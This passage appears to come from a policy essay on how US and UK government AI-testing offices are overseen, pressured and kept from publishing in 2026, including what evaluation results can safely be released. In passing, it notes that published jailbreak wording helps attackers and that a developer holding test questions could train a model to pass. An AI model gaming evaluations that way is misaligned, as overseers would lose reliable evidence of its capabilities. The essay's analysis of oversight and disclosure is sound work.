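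Asking for an unclassified answer with a secret annex is sensible because it lets senators read the sensitive details while everyone else learns what the policy is. But letters do not oblige officials to explain themselves in public. Congress could do more by holding hearings, attaching conditions to funding or writing the centre's tasks into law. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called Congress "missing in action". According to Transformer, a House committee did take up a bill later that month that would establish the centre in law and calls for a study of whether it should leave NIST.

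British ministers sit in Parliament and must regularly answer questions there, so peers and MPs can press them more routinely. Members of the House of Lords challenged the government on the institute's name in 2026, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee which new models the institute had received. But Kyle did not need Parliament's approval for the new remit, and he announced it in Munich ten days before he made his written statement to Parliament.

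Some people, including expert witnesses before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, were still calling for legislation in 2026. But the institute still lacks the statutory footing that the government planned for it in 2024, so in both countries the executive can rewrite the testers' mandate without a vote.

### Pressure on the testers

The American centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after four days, which some officials blamed on its feud with Anthropic, his former employer. The White House was not applying a general rule against people from AI companies, since Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, stayed on. There is still a reasonable argument against letting someone oversee tests of a company he has just left.

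Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and named NIST director Arvind Raman acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Fall's resignation is weaker evidence of interference, because neither he nor the department is known to have given a political reason. Still, an acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time to defend a small office in disputes with the White House.

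On 19 August the Commerce Department changed its scientific integrity policy, the rules meant to protect its researchers from political interference. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, dated 23 September, that objected to the change. According to the letter, the department had dropped commitments to guard against the suppression, delay or alteration of data and removed a reference to independent review of scientific work.

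The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics and does not discuss AI testing. According to the letter, the policy covers the department and "its agencies", which on an ordinary reading includes NIST and therefore the centre. NIST may also have its own rules. The change cannot have caused the halt, which came ten weeks earlier. The older commitments were apparently still in force when White House officials told the centre to stop publishing. Either nobody thought those commitments applied to a decision made on security grounds, or they were too weak to prevent it.

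Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. Such an arrangement makes it hard to find out whether an official has asked for a different conclusion, partly because there is no formal change to tell Congress whom to question. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre now publishes so little that outsiders would struggle to notice.

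Companies can also threaten a tester's independence, sometimes by helping the tester. The Journal reported that OpenAI had talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. A company may sincerely want a competent government tester, but an office that needs the main company it tests to lobby for its survival has a reason to avoid offending that company.

British ministers could put similar pressure on AISI, which has also had three directors since early 2025. Nobody has publicly reported a minister removing a director over a finding or stopping a publication. The institute published unfavourable results about Astra while it still needed OpenAI's consent to test later models. This is good evidence of independence in that case but gives no assurance about future ones, because the institute has no legal protection from ministers and no right to test a model if a company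 refuses.

### Who can act on a finding

The American government has shown that it can restrict models without relying on the new testing process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center noted that this came before the classified process could have been running, and that officials had apparently acted on a tip from another company. De Mooy says the models were shut down for 19 days.

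It is less clear what would happen after an ordinary test. If officials find a serious fault on the twenty-eighth day and the developer disagrees about how bad it is, the developer can still release the model under the order. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back innovation.

A developer would still hesitate to risk a dispute with the administration. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center, but other companies had seen what such a dispute could lead to. The testing is therefore less voluntary in practice than in law. This gives officials power over releases, with no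 published standard for when they will use it.

Members of Congress have proposed formalizing that power. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That would settle who can require a test, but it would not by itself make the results public. Under the draft Great American AI Act, companies would need a licensed outside auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

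The American centre has no such power. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

The British institute's position is simpler and weaker. It cannot block a release or compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that compulsory access would require legislation. Its findings matter when a developer accepts them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done by listing vulnerabilities it found. A British law could require tests before a company offers a model in Britain, but the law would be much harder to enforce against an American company willing to launch elsewhere first.

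### What testers can safely publish

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. If a report gives the exact wording of a successful jailbreak, readers can use it until the developer fixes the fault, and a tested recipe for a toxin stays dangerous for much longer. A government may also use a new model to find flaws in its own networks, and it should not publish those flaws before repairing them. Test questions are worth protecting too, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass.

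An opinion column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the American government would also want to keep results private because early testing gives it a head start on both offensive and defensive uses of a model. The column concedes that secret testing does not inspire confidence, and notes that governments do not approve medicines or test cars that way. The Associated Press also draws a comparison with car testing, in which federal researchers crash cars and share the data with the public.

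Software security is a closer comparison than car testing, because a published crash result does not help anyone cause a crash. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first, allow time for a fix and then publish. AI testers could handle jailbreaks the same way, although developers may not be able to fix them as completely as ordinary software flaws.

De Mooy suggests that officials publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests secret. She bases this on export controls. For decades American officials published the thresholds at which controls applied, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept their assessment methods classified. Companies knew when the rules covered them without learning anything about the government's techniques.

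The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key and get the same answer, whereas a model's hacking score depends on how the testers run it. For example, a model that fails a task can succeed when given a larger token budget. A public threshold would therefore be of little use unless officials also disclosed some of the test conditions, such as the token budget, the tools and whether the company's filters were on.

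Existing reports show how much testers can release without obvious harm. The British institute has published how often Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, but not the details readers would need to repeat it. The 21-page American assessment of GLM-5.2 gives benchmark scores and margins of error. A reasonable minimum for any frontier model would be to publish the version tested, the subjects covered, the test conditions, the overall results and whether the developer had corrected the faults found. For biological and chemical weapons, testers might have to publish only a broad conclusion.

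The framework should be easier to disclose than the test results. An attacker gains little from knowing which law the government relies on, how long a review lasts or who can appeal. Some of the named partners may have a fair claim to privacy, because their names came from companies' customer lists, but officials could publish the criteria for choosing them. The seven-page framework may contain a few sensitive passages, but the government has claimed that it cannot release any of it, and outsiders have to take this on trust unless a court decides otherwise.

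### Whether the word "security" explains the American halt

Securitisation, a theory from political science, seems to fit these events. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how a leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state or something else people value. The leader then claims the right to deal with it by exceptional means, outside the usual rules and open debate. This works only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The threat may be real, since the theory is about what people allow once they have accepted that something is a matter of security.

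Amos Toh of the Brennan Center similarly argues that the administration frames model safety as a national security question that needs secrecy. The government's refusal to release the framework also fits this description, because its first ground was national security. So does the export-control order against Anthropic, which was an exceptional measure. Executive Order 14409 fits less well, since it is voluntary and expressly rules out licensing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, commented that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation.

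A security mandate alone does not explain why the American centre stopped publishing assessments. Lutnick directed the centre to focus on national security in June 2025, and it kept publishing for another year. Britain provides even stronger evidence, because it put the word "security" in its institute's name, which the American centre has never done, and the British institute kept publishing on some of the same models.

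The growing danger of the models better explains the timing. Mythos appeared in April 2026 and alarmed officials who had previously taken little interest in testing. But the British institute published its findings on Mythos within a week, so the danger alone did not make silence necessary. The centre also disclosed, in its GLM-5.2 report, how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could build attacks on browser software. Officials would presumably have removed those scores if they had thought them too dangerous to publish.

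The Journal's sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Others in the administration were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. These sources were anonymous participants in the quarrel and had reasons to describe a rival as hungry for power. Cairncross may simply have wanted one office to decide what the government disclosed while it built the new process.

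Either way, the decision looks more like a choice by officials than a consequence of the mandate. The language of security still mattered because it gave officials a reason others found hard to reject and legal grounds for withholding records. But it did not persuade everyone. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role but still wanted the centre to publish, the Democratic senators asked for public rules, and OpenAI wanted a stronger centre. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would call this incomplete acceptance by the audience. The halt went ahead because the White House did not need the consent of Budd, the senators or OpenAI.

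If the mandate caused the halt, we can expect publication to resume only after someone rewrites the centre's tasks. If particular officials caused it, their successors could let the centre publish again under the same six tasks, as it did until June 2026.
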